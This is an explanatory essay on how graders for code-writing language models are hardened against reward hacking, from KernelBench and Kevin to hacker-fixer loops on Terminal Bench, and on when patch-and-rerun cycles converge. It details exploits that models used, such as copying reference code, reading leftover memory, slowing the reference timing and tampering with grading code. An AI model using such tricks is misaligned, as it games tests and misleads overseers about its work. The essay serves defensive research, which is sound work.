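A team can measure how many valid programs a stricter grader rejects by keeping a collection of working programs, running them through each new version of the grader and counting the rejections. This is much easier than measuring how a ban affects a robot's performance, which requires training the robot again without the ban. Many teams that train language models to write code have tightened their graders without publishing such a count. Two studies from 2026 did count rejections, and in one of them a grader that stopped every attack in the test also rejected every valid program.

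### How KernelBench scores a program

Much of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run parallel computations on graphics processors. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks writing them among the most demanding jobs in systems programming. Most AI researchers avoid it by using PyTorch, a Python library whose ready-made operations call kernels tuned by specialists. A custom kernel can still be faster, often because it fuses several operations so that the processor doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory.

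KernelBench contains 250 such problems: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each problem includes a reference program in PyTorch. The model must write a faster replacement, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its processors, or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python. The verifier runs both programs on random inputs, checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance, and times them. The speedup is $T_{\text{ref}}/T_{\text{new}}$, the reference program's time divided by the new program's time. An exploit can get past the output check or distort either time.

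### Kevin's four bans

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used KernelBench to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Each program earned

$$S = c\left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{new}}}\right),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. A copy of the reference program is always correct and runs at the reference speed, so it scores 1.3 even though the model has written no kernel. Early in training, when most real attempts fail and score 0, copies may be the only programs that earn anything, and training then reinforces them.

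The team responded with rules that gave zero to any program containing certain code. Exploits in early runs with smaller models led to the first three rules. The team added the fourth after switching to a stronger model.

| Zero score for code containing | Exploit behind the rule | Valid programs the rule can reject |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.nn` | Copying the PyTorch reference | Custom kernels that use `torch.nn` only to store their weights |
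| `try` or `except` | A broken kernel with PyTorch as the fallback | Programs that fall back from one custom kernel to another |
| `pass` | Inheriting the reference program and adding nothing | Working programs with an empty placeholder somewhere |
| Any PyTorch functional operator | Rewriting the trivial steps and leaving the slow one in PyTorch | Programs that leave one step to a well-tuned library and speed up the rest |

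Read literally, the ban on `torch.nn` would reject the kernel that Baronio and colleagues showcase, because it keeps its weights in a `torch.nn` container. That kernel computes a three-dimensional convolution and three less compute-intensive operations 1.93 times as fast as PyTorch. The instructions to the model exempt `torch.nn` containers that hold weights, so the real check presumably did too.

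Banning `try` and `pass` probably does little harm, because nearly every valid program that uses these words has an equivalent that doesn't, just as the walking robot forbidden to start with its left leg could start with its right. A model in training only needs to learn to write the equivalent. The bans still look crude, and a plain text search would be cruder, since it would also reject programs for comments, where programmers often write phrases like "second pass over the data".

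The ban on PyTorch operators is different, because a program without them may be slower. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Triton and found that the models couldn't match NVIDIA's library for convolutions. One of the better programs used the library for the convolution and fused most of the other steps. Its own kernels took up 86% of the processor's running time, but Kevin's rule would have given it zero. In another program, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy", the custom kernel took up 0.014% of the time. The ban treats both programs alike. The share of running time separates them easily, and Liu and colleagues added it to their score.

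Whether Kevin's rule falsely rejects the 86% program depends on the task. Baronio and colleagues told the model to replace PyTorch's operators with raw CUDA kernels, and a program that calls a library convolution doesn't meet that requirement, though it would satisfy someone who just wants a fast network. The ban partly changed the task from producing a fast network to writing raw CUDA kernels.

There is something to be said for this. A model that may call the library has little reason to practise convolutions, and the 1.93 result came from a model that had to write its own. It took seven rounds of revision. The first version ran at 1.06 times PyTorch's speed, the second didn't compile and the third fell to 0.61, but the change that slowed the third, done better, took the fourth to 1.19. To avoid discouraging such detours, Baronio and colleagues gave each round its own score plus a discounted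 share of later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, S_i .$$

By this formula, a program that scores zero can still earn about 0.9 if the next revision reaches a speedup of 1.93. The bans therefore remove a program's own score but don't necessarily rule it out as a step toward a higher-scoring one.

After training, Kevin produced a correct kernel for 82% of the test problems, up from 56% for the model it started from, and the average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. Baronio and colleagues don't report a run without the fourth ban, so the ban's effect on these gains is unknown. They fixed one exploit without banning anything or rejecting any valid program. The verifier ran the reference program just before the new one, so the new program could pick up the reference's leftover output in memory and pass without computing all of its own. To prevent this, they reversed the order of the two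 runs.

### Checks on what the program does

Checks that search for forbidden or required text also let exploits through. AutoTriton, an earlier model, was trained under a rule that gave zero to any program without the line that declares a Triton kernel. Liu and colleagues still counted about 10% of its programs for KernelBench's single operations as exploits, including some that declared a kernel but never called it.

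In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) use a tool that starts at a program's entry point, follows every name to the code it refers to, and gives the program zero unless this leads to a custom kernel. A program with a library convolution and one custom kernel passes. A program whose custom kernel does nothing useful would also pass, so a language model then checks the code for six known classes of exploit. The model can also apply an "unknown category" label, which may catch new exploits but could also catch valid programs that are unfamiliar. *Kernel Foundry* (2026) uses a similar judge and discards any program that the judge rates as more than 50% likely to be cheating.

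Liu and colleagues watch the program run and mark it incorrect if no Triton kernel executes. Their training stalled after about 50 steps without this check, and the share of exploits on the chains of operations fell from about 20% to 3% with it. However, the check also rejects programs that became faster without any custom kernel. Some KernelBench problems contain a step that changes nothing, such as taking the maximum of a single number, and a program can save time by leaving it out. Researchers who want to measure kernel-writing call that an exploit, while an engineer would call it an optimisation. Tehrani and colleagues avoided this disagreement by removing such problems from their version of the benchmark.

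*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats an anomalously large speedup as a hard failure, with the same score as a program that doesn't compile. This rule can't distinguish a real breakthrough from a timing error, so training would steer the model away from a valid kernel even if it were the best the model had written. Liu and colleagues instead count any speedup above 3 as 3, so a genuine tenfold speedup earns no more than a threefold one but still receives the maximum score.

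In a study of attacks on KernelBench, described below, the researchers had planned to count speedups of 10 or more as successful attacks. They raised the threshold to 12 because a few programs with speedups between 10 and 12 had used TF32, a faster and less precise number format, and were arguably legitimate.

Zhang and colleagues enabled TF32 in the reference program too, so a new program can still use the format but gains no unfair advantage from it. They also added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. These caught, for example, a kernel with a reported speedup of 374 that skipped its computation because the usual inputs were never negative. The tests keep the input sizes fixed, because tailoring a kernel to a fixed size is a normal optimisation that the researchers didn't want to penalise. With both changes, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43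 to 0.88. On the chains of operations, most of the fall came from the fairer reference, which lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85.

### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

All these checks came from people who had seen particular exploits. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the patch-and-rerun cycle and measured its effect on valid programs. They first audited 1,968 command-line tasks for AI agents and found that current models could exploit the verifiers of 323 (16%) without seeing the verifiers' code. Many tasks had several unrelated exploits, so one patch per task would not have been enough.

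Their loop gives a language model three roles:

- The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read summaries of its earlier failures.
- The fixer sees the successful attack and edits the verifier to block it. It can also mark the attack as a legitimate solution and leave the verifier alone.
- The solver attempts the task honestly under the patched verifier.

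The loop keeps a patch only if the solver passes. Otherwise it discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong. It stops and labels the task "robust" when the hacker fails three times in one round. It also stops when the fixer has classified three attacks in a row as legitimate, or after ten rounds of attack and repair. Tasks that the solver can't complete under the original verifier never enter the loop.

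The option to call an attack legitimate matters because models told to cheat often solve the problem instead. Rajan also found this when auditing tests for bug fixes. In Zhong and colleagues' audit, a quarter of the attackers' passing attempts were honest solutions.

Two additions help a weak hacker find more exploits. First, it can read the verifier's code, which a model in ordinary training or testing can't. Speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, and on one problem the hacker slowed down the reference program to get a reported speedup of 93,862. None of 49 attempts by a stronger model without access to the code did this. Second, the fixers share a pool of defences. When a fixer finds a patch that would suit other tasks with the same grading code, it adds the patch to the pool, and the other tasks' fixers spend their next round importing it instead of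 facing an attack. Each task must run its own hacker between imports. Rounds spent importing don't count towards the limit of ten, so a run can last more than ten rounds.

The solver makes a single attempt, so it reliably catches only patches that reject most of the solutions it tends to write. If a patch rejects 10% of the valid solutions the solver might write, and the solver would otherwise always succeed, the patch has a 90% chance of passing this check. Ten such patches that reject solutions independently would leave only about a third of the valid ones.

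### No attacks and no valid programs

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on the 100 single-operation problems, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. To save time, they replaced the solver with the benchmark's own reference solution, so the loop kept a patch if that one program still passed.

They then tested the verifier for square-matrix multiplication, which works the same way as the verifiers for the other 99 problems. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote three sets of programs: "hinted" attacks that followed descriptions of 15 publicly known exploits, "unhinted" attacks that the models had to come up with on their own, and honest attempts. The team scored the same programs with every version of the verifier, so any change in the results comes from the verifier. The table gives the share of each set that passed.

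| Verifier | Gemini: hinted attacks | Gemini: unhinted attacks | Gemini: honest | Opus: hinted attacks | Opus: unhinted attacks | Opus: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% | 44% | 61% | 90% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 11, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
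| Round 13, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% | 11% | 2% | 90% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% | 15% | 2% | 92% |
| Rounds 8, 11 and 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 92% |

By round 8 the loop had stopped every attack, but the verifier also accepted no honest programs. Some attacks had inspected or altered the grading code from inside, so the fixers disabled the Python features that let a program examine its surroundings. PyTorch's standard function for loading a custom CUDA kernel, which the task's instructions recommend, needs those features to find the file that called it. The reference solution never uses this function, so it still passed and the loop kept the patch.

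A less drastic defence ran each timed trial in a fresh thread to stop programs from doing untimed work in the background. This broke programs that open their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, because a connection opened in one trial was no longer valid in the next.

The results at round 11 separate the two faults. While importing defences from the pool, the fixer tried a program that used the loading function, without being told to. The program failed, so the fixer narrowed the defence, and valid programs began to pass again. Over the next two rounds, it imported the broad version of the defence from other tasks, whose fixers had not run this test, and overwrote its own correction. The pool, which had spread 171 patches from 45 tasks, also spread this false rejection.

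Zhong and colleagues then gave the fixer the final verifier and one honest program that had failed, and asked for the smallest change that would let the program pass. This one request fixed both faults. The relaxed verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest programs and 92% of Opus's, at least as many as the original verifier had, and still blocked every attack.

At round 5, the same relaxation raised the pass rate of Gemini's hinted attacks from 5% to 41% and of its unhinted attacks from 0% to 61%. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the jump, but the unrelaxed verifier had probably blocked these attacks only because it rejected nearly everything that loaded a kernel in the usual way. By round 8 the loop had added other defences that stopped the attacks, so restoring the loading function did no harm. Opus's attacks at round 5 passed equally often with and without the relaxation, so the two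 faults had been blocking only Gemini's attacks.

A falling attack rate can't be interpreted without the acceptance rate for honest programs. At round 5, the unrelaxed verifier accepted 15% of Opus's hinted attacks and none of its honest programs, so any Opus program that passed was an attack.

### Declaring victory after two rounds

The team also ran the loop without its two additions, so the hacker could not read the verifier and the fixers had no pool. This version labeled the problem robust after two rounds, which meant only that a fairly weak model had failed to hack it three times in a row. At that point 52% of Gemini's hinted attacks still worked, and Opus's attacks succeeded exactly as often as they had against the original verifier.

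With the pool but no access to the code, the loop stopped after five rounds, and its verifier let through 6% of Gemini's hinted attacks. With access but no pool, it stopped after eight rounds and the verifier let through 2%. All three verifiers accepted as many honest programs as the original. Zhong and colleagues describe the relaxation only for the full loop, so the version with access and no pool seems to have achieved nearly the same protection without the false rejections. This is consistent with the pool's having helped bring back the broken defence at round 12, but each version was run only once, so the evidence is weak.

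### What happened on Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as repairing a script or configuring a server. Here the loop used a language model as the solver, so it tested each patch against a fresh attempt instead of one fixed answer. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39.2% to 16.7% without hints and from about 50% to 39% with hints. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, which means that tightening the verifiers removed about one in seven honest passes.

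That is the closest thing to a direct answer to how many valid programs such patches reject. The drop is statistically significant if the three attempts at each task are treated as independent, but they aren't fully independent. The share of tasks with at least one honest pass also fell, from 84.4% to 74.0%, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Some of the lost passes may also have been honest attempts with a mistake that the original tests missed, in which case the stricter verifier was right to reject them. A language model that reviewed the attempts found almost no cheating among the honest passes, but it wasn't checking for mistakes.

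One clear false rejection, or nearly clear, involves logistic regression, a method that fits weights $w$ to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The task was to debug a program that does the fitting by repeatedly following the gradient $\nabla L(w)$, the direction in which the error $L$ changes fastest. Attackers had faked the signal that the fitting had finished. The fixer added a test that compared the program's gradient with a reference, which stopped them. But some honest solutions changed what the program minimises, for example by adding a standard penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. The gradient then becomes

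$$\nabla L(w) + \lambda w ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the program fails the test for any $\lambda$ large enough to notice. The fixer had turned one way of solving the problem into the definition of solving it. (If the instructions had asked for unpenalised fitting, the test would have been fair.)

For another task, no patch to the verifier could work. The agent had to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the verifier can't read the underlying disk from inside the sealed test environment, and ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. A verifier that checks only the result must therefore accept both methods or reject both. The only fixes are to record the agent's actions or to run the task where the verifier can read the disk.

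Results from reduced versions of the loop show how many more valid programs were rejected with each increase in protection. The figures for the original verifiers combine three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Terminal Bench verifiers | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.3% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Pool, hacker can't read the verifier | 22.3% | 56.2% | 77.0% |
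| Hacker can read the verifier, no pool | 24.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
| Both | 16.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% |

The pool alone nearly halved the success rate of unhinted attacks and lowered the honest pass rate by about two points. Letting the hacker read the code as well lowered the attack success rate by another 5 points and the honest pass rate by 12 more. That is a poor trade if the concern is a model stumbling on exploits during training. It looks better if somebody may try the published attacks, which the pool alone didn't stop. Those hinted attacks became slightly more successful, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the fixers' additional grading scripts gave the hacker more to exploit.

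### Keeping a collection of valid solutions

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which moves the verifier to a separate environment that the agent can't touch and sets stricter conditions for accepting patches. A reviewing model first rejects any patch that weakens a real test or changes what the task requires. The patched verifier must then accept every program in a collection of known valid solutions. Finally, a new solver must succeed from the instructions alone, and its solution is added to the collection.

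Tightening the graders on 102 Terminal Bench tasks changed the honest pass rate by no more than about two points for each of the three models tested. For Claude Opus 5, the honest pass rate went from 93.1% to 91.2%, while the success rate of unhinted attacks fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. Attackers who could read the verifier's code still succeeded 63.1% of the time, down from 99.3%. This is much better than the earlier loss of 11 points, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the models were stronger and the team chose tasks for which it already had valid solutions, which probably favours easier tasks.

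Zeng and colleagues ran a side experiment to isolate the effect of the acceptance checks. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and had the fixer write a single repair against all of them, once with the checks and once without.

| One repair per task, tested with Opus 5 | Honest attempts | Unhinted attacks | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
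| With acceptance checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Without acceptance checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |

Without the checks, the repair rejected about 11 percentage points more of the honest attempts. With them, it lost almost no honest attempts but stopped fewer attacks. The unchecked repair probably stopped some of the additional attacks by rejecting honest work along with them, as happened at round 5 on KernelBench. The experiment switched all the checks on or off at once, so it can't show how much the collection of valid solutions contributed.

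The KernelBench results do show how much depends on what is in such a collection. If a patch breaks a share $p$ of valid programs, a collection of $n$ programs drawn at random from them will miss the fault with probability

$$(1-p)^n .$$

At round 11, the fresh threads broke about 4% of the honest programs written by Gemini and 76% of those written by Opus, whose programs more often open their own connection to the matrix library. A test on ten Gemini programs would have missed the fault about two times in three, while a test on just two Opus programs would have caught it 94% of the time. Testing programs from several models, or programs that solve the problem in several ways, is therefore more useful than testing a large number of similar ones.

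Cheng and colleagues have a method for finding such variety, although they use it for training. They group correct kernels by structure, such as how each divides the work and uses memory, and keep four to eight from across the groups. Earlier, when they kept only the best kernel for each problem, the variety of the model's output, measured by its entropy, fell to about a tenth of its previous level. A collection of only the fastest programs would be similarly narrow.

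Even a varied collection has limits. It contains only finished solutions, so checking a patch against it won't show whether the patch also rejects the half-working programs through which a model would have learned to write them. Somebody has to decide whether a library convolution counts as a solution before adding one, so the collection can't be used to answer that question. It also contains only kinds of solution that somebody has already found, so a patch could pass the check and still reject a kernel that is faster than anyone thought possible.

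Earlier patches also affect which solutions enter the collection. Zeng and colleagues add a new solution only after it passes the current verifier, so a kind of program rejected in one round can't be added in the next. A collection built only from programs that Kevin's grader had accepted would contain no library convolutions, and replaying it would suggest that the ban on them had never rejected anything.

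## When does patching and rerunning come to an end?

Zhong and colleagues ran their full loop on KernelBench for 14 rounds, about a day of computing, and the hacker was still finding new exploits when they stopped the run. The stripped-down version of the loop stopped by itself after two rounds, with the verifier still easy to exploit. Neither run shows how many exploits there were, or whether more patching would have eliminated them.

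Other fields use the same cycle as a standard algorithm. Mathematicians use it to optimise under more constraints than anyone could list, and computer scientists use it to generate programs. In each round they find a candidate, find a way it fails, and add a constraint that rules out that candidate. They have proved when this cycle ends, which helps explain why patching exploits so often doesn't end.

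### Counting the patches

Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is an exploit, and whenever the search finds one, the designers ban everything within 0.05 of it. The range can be divided into 20 pieces of length 0.05. Each ban covers the whole piece that contains the exploit, so at most 20 patches remove every exploit.

Ten patches are enough if the exploits happen to appear at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, because each ban then covers a new stretch of 0.1. A search that starts at 0 and always moves to the nearest exploit still allowed, just past the edge of the last ban, needs all 20 patches.

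If the designers ban only the exact number found, they never finish, because infinitely many others remain. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, but the usual 64-bit format has more than four billion billion between 0 and 1, so in practice the designers still never finish.

Most candidates consist of more than one number. With $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, let a ban cover every candidate that is within 0.05 of the exploit in all $d$ of them. The same argument now divides the space into boxes and gives a limit of

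$$20^d$$

patches, which for $d = 10$ is about $10^{13}$. Even perfectly placed bans would number at least $10^{10}$. And ten numbers is very few, since the neural network that controls a walking robot has thousands.

Wider bans end the patching sooner but remove more legitimate solutions. In the table, legitimate solutions surround the exploits, and the losses are multiples of the space the exploits take up.

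| Reach of each ban | Most patches, $d=1$ | Most legitimate space lost, $d=1$ | Most patches, $d=10$ | Most legitimate space lost, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 | $10^{20}$ | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.1 | $10^{13}$ | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | about 1 million | 57 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

A reach of 0.05 is a decent compromise when each candidate is described by one number, but there is no decent compromise with ten numbers. Even a reach of 0.25 could take a million patches, and by then the bans could have removed 57 times as much legitimate space as exploit space. Banning whatever lies close to the last exploit therefore won't work for most real candidates, unless the exploits sit in a few small clusters.

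The designers may not need to remove every exploit, though. If the search always returns the highest scorer, they can stop once that is a legitimate solution. In the one-number example, if larger numbers score higher and the best legitimate solution beats every exploit below 0.7, six patches are enough. Evolution and reinforcement learning don't reliably return the highest scorer, so they can still return a lower-scoring exploit.

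### Cutting planes

Kelley published one of the earliest versions of the cycle in 1960, and Elhedhli, Goffin and Vial (2000) credit Cheney and Goldstein with proposing it independently. This version applies when the legitimate solutions form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set.

As a small example, suppose that the score is $x$ itself, the search covers $-2$ to $2$, and a candidate is legitimate if $g(x) = x^2 - 1 \le 0$. The best legitimate solution is 1. Kelley's method doesn't use the curved rule directly. At each illegitimate candidate $x_k$ it adds a straight rule, called a cut, based on the slope of $g$ at that point:

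$$g(x_k) + g'(x_k)\,(x - x_k) \le 0 .$$

The search first returns 2, and the cut there limits $x$ to at most 1.25. The search then returns 1.25, and the second cut lowers the limit to 1.025. A third cut lowers it to about 1.0003. A convex curve never lies below its tangent, so no cut rules out a legitimate solution. If the score is linear, the starting region is closed and bounded, and $g$ is convex with bounded slopes there, then any point that the candidates come arbitrarily close to infinitely often is an optimal solution.

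But 1.0003 still breaks the rule, and so will every later candidate in this example. In practice, people stop when the violation is small enough to ignore.

Convexity is a strong assumption for robots or programs. Cully's six-legged robot could walk on its feet or upside down on its elbows, and a body position halfway between the two would probably fail at both. If an exploit lies on the straight line between two good solutions, any straight cut that removes the exploit also removes at least one of the solutions.

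### Infinitely many tests

Thompson wanted circuits that worked across a range of temperatures. Even the range from 20°C to 40°C contains infinitely many temperatures, so nobody can test them all. Jerry Blankenship and James Falk published an algorithm for problems of this sort in 1976. Let $x$ stand for the component values of a circuit, $f(x)$ for its cost and $y$ for the temperature, and let $g(x,y) \le 0$ mean that the circuit works at that temperature. The problem is

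$$\min_{x \in X} f(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } y \in Y .$$

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest circuit that passes the tests so far.
2. Find the temperature at which this circuit fails worst.
3. If it doesn't fail anywhere, stop. Otherwise add that temperature to the tests and return to step 1.

A legitimate circuit works at every temperature in the range by definition, so an added test can't reject one.

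*Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) gives the conditions for convergence. If $X$ and $Y$ are closed and bounded, $f$ and $g$ are continuous, and steps 1 and 2 each find the true optimum, the costs converge to the cost of the best legitimate solution, even without convexity.

This follows from the covering argument again. Under these conditions, if a circuit fails a test by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$, every circuit within a certain distance $\delta$ of it fails the same test, and the same $\delta$ works for every round. Each new candidate must therefore be at least $\delta$ away from all the earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. So the algorithm finds a circuit that fails by no more than $\varepsilon$ after finitely many rounds.

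An unbounded region can hold infinitely many points that far apart, and *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables* shows that convergence can then fail. With a tolerance of zero, the algorithm may never reach a circuit that passes every test. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) modifies the algorithm so that, under mild assumptions, it finds a solution that meets a target cost, or proves that there is none, in finitely many rounds.

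Even when patching ends after finitely many rounds, it can take a lot of them. Turan and colleagues show a problem with one variable, between 0 and 6, whose best legitimate value is 2. Larger values look better, so the algorithm starts at 6 and works down, and it needs 27 added constraints to reach 2. The single constraint for $y = 2$ would have been enough. The algorithm is slow here because it always adds the constraint that the current candidate violates most, which rules out candidates only down to slightly below the current one. Turan and colleagues instead add the constraint that most worsens the best objective value still attainable, which usually takes far fewer rounds. Finding the best such constraint may be as hard as solving the original problem, so they use a locally best one.

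Adding any test that the candidate fails isn't enough. Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios (2019), in *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods*, disproved a published claim that it was. In their counterexample the goal is to make $x$ as large as possible between $-1$ and 1, subject to $2x \le y$ for every $y$ between $-1$ and 1. The strictest of these rules is the one for $y = -1$, so the answer is $x = -\tfrac12$. The search starts at $x = 1$. A careless tester notices that this fails at $y = 1$ and adds the rule $2x \le 1$, so the search returns $\tfrac12$. The tester notices that $\tfrac12$ fails at $y = \tfrac12$, and the search returns $\tfrac14$. The candidates continue as

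$$1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac18,\ \dots$$

and never get below 0.

Each of these patches removes half as much as the one before, so everything between $-\tfrac12$ and 0 stays allowed forever, though all of it is illegitimate. A designer would still see steady progress, because each patch removes a real violation and a range of others near it, and none rejects a legitimate solution. Harwood and colleagues prove that the method converges if every failure the tester finds is at least some fixed fraction as bad as the worst one. Ensuring this requires some idea of how bad the worst failure is.

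Keeping every constraint makes each round slower. Wang and Yuan (2015) distinguish discretisation methods, which keep all constraints, from exchange methods, which drop some as they add others. Dropping constraints carelessly can bring back an old violation, and the cycle may then alternate between the same two failures. A team that wants to retire old bans faces the same risk. *Cutting-Plane Methods without Nested Constraint Sets* gives conditions under which it is safe to drop constraints that the current solution satisfies with room to spare.

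### Counterexamples in program synthesis

Automatic programming avoids the enormous patch counts in the covering example. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a system in which a programmer writes part of a program and leaves holes for the computer to fill. One component fills the holes so that the program works on every test input so far. Another, the validator, looks for an input on which the program fails. If it finds one, the system adds this counterexample to the tests and repeats the cycle. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

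In Solar-Lezama's simplest example, the program multiplies $x$ by an unknown constant, and the result must equal $x + x$. Suppose the first test input is 0. Any constant passes, so the system might propose 5. The validator finds that 5 fails when $x = 1$. Adding 1 to the tests rules out every constant except 2, so this one patch removes all the wrong answers.

The method can avoid $20^d$ because a test of behaviour removes every candidate that behaves wrongly on that input, whether or not it resembles the exploit that prompted the test. Across 30 problems, Solar-Lezama found that the number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates. The fit is loose, but the fitted line gives about five rounds for $10^{13}$ candidates.

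Solar-Lezama explains that a few inputs usually cover everything that can go wrong. For example, a program that removes an item from a linked list has to handle an item in the middle, the first item, the last item and the only item. If it gets those right, it probably works on every list. This doesn't hold for a program that adds two small numbers by looking up the answer in a table that starts empty. Each counterexample fills in one entry, much like banning one exact exploit at a time, so the system needed as many rounds as there were possible inputs.

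If the number of candidates is finite, the cycle must end, because every round removes at least one of them. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) give a general result that the cycle ends with a correct program if the set of candidates is finite, contains a correct program, and loses at least one wrong candidate with each new example. With infinitely many candidates, the cycle may never end. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a hole that must hold a whole number whose binary digits alternate forever. No such number exists, but some number always fits the digits tested so far, so the system would keep proposing candidates forever.

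Jha and Seshia also show that choosing better counterexamples can help only up to a point. The teaching dimension is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the right program, and picks the most informative examples, needs for the hardest program in the set. In the worst case, the cycle needs at least that many. For the addition table, even a perfect teacher would have to go through every entry.

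### Four requirements

These methods differ in their mathematics, but they need much the same things to end well:

1. No patch removes a legitimate solution.
2. Each patch removes more than the one exploit found, and the amount doesn't shrink towards zero from round to round.
3. Finitely many patches of this kind can cover all the exploits that remain.
4. The search finds an exploit whenever one remains.

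If a patch removes legitimate solutions, the cycle may still end, but leave few solutions worth keeping. If patches are too narrow or the exploits too spread out, the cycle may never end. If the search misses exploits, the cycle ends too early.

The methods also assume that a patch only removes candidates. Replacing a score, as Krcah did, in effect starts a new cycle with a new set of exploits.

A cycle that meets the requirements is sure to end well, but most teams that patch exploits can't show that theirs does. Sometimes the cycle ends anyway, as it did after one repair to NERO's game engine.

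Adding tests of behaviour comes closest to meeting the first requirement. GenProg's sixth test for nullhttpd checked that the server still handled POST requests, as it must after any legitimate repair. Banning a visible feature, as Kevin did with PyTorch operators, could rule out a legitimate solution. The second and third requirements favour fixing a cause that many exploits share, as Sims did by making the calculation of motion more accurate.

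The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet. Solar-Lezama's validator can check every input up to a set size, but an evolutionary run or a language model told to attack a verifier only tries things for a while. Luck can also hide an exploit, as it did for Ofria's programs. And a tester can have a systematic blind spot. In one of Jha and Seshia's examples, every candidate program accepts the whole numbers from 0 up to some limit. If the correct limit is 10 and a candidate's limit is 100, all of the candidate's mistakes are above 10. A tester that never tries a number larger than the largest correct example seen so far will find nothing wrong, however long the testing goes on. Jha and Seshia modelled this tester on engineers in industry who simulate a system only for about as long as its known good runs last.

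### How much does a clean run prove?

A clean run is a search that finds no exploit. Suppose that each run finds one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the largest value for which a result this clean would still happen at least 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of an exploit per run |
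|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Beyond about 30 runs, the bound is close to $3/n$.

Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues each built a loop that stops after three failed attacks. On their own, three failures could still come from an attacker that succeeds more than half the time. The attempts aren't quite independent, since later ones can draw on reports of earlier failures and may be better than fresh attempts, but three is still a small number.

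Stopping at the first clean round makes matters worse. Suppose the patches achieve nothing and each attack keeps succeeding half the time. All three attacks in a round then fail with probability $1/8$. Over ten rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.74 ,$$

so Zhong and colleagues' rule would label about three quarters of such verifiers "robust". Zeng and colleagues added two conditions. The loop must have accepted at least one repair, and no earlier attack on the same version may have earned the target reward. This stops the loop from calling a verifier robust after an attack has already beaten that version, but it doesn't help if each repair leaves another exploit that is just as easy to find.

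More attempts would be affordable. Zeng and colleagues estimate that hardening a Terminal Bench task cost an average of $1.45 in model charges, including attacks and repairs. Requiring 30 failed attempts instead of three would raise that cost, but probably not enough to matter for a benchmark people will use for years.

In their own evaluation, Claude Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across three benchmarks without hints before hardening. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. This is good evidence that exploits became much rarer on average, but three failures on any one task are still consistent with a success rate of up to 63% on that task.

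Training is more demanding than testing because a model in training makes so many attempts. Ruling out an exploit that turns up once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without it. If a training run includes 100,000 attempts, such an exploit will turn up about 100 times, and each time the learning algorithm will make it more likely.

### A different searcher

The bound applies only to the search that produced the clean runs. A stronger model, a longer search, a different starting point or more information gives a different $p$, which the old runs do not bound.

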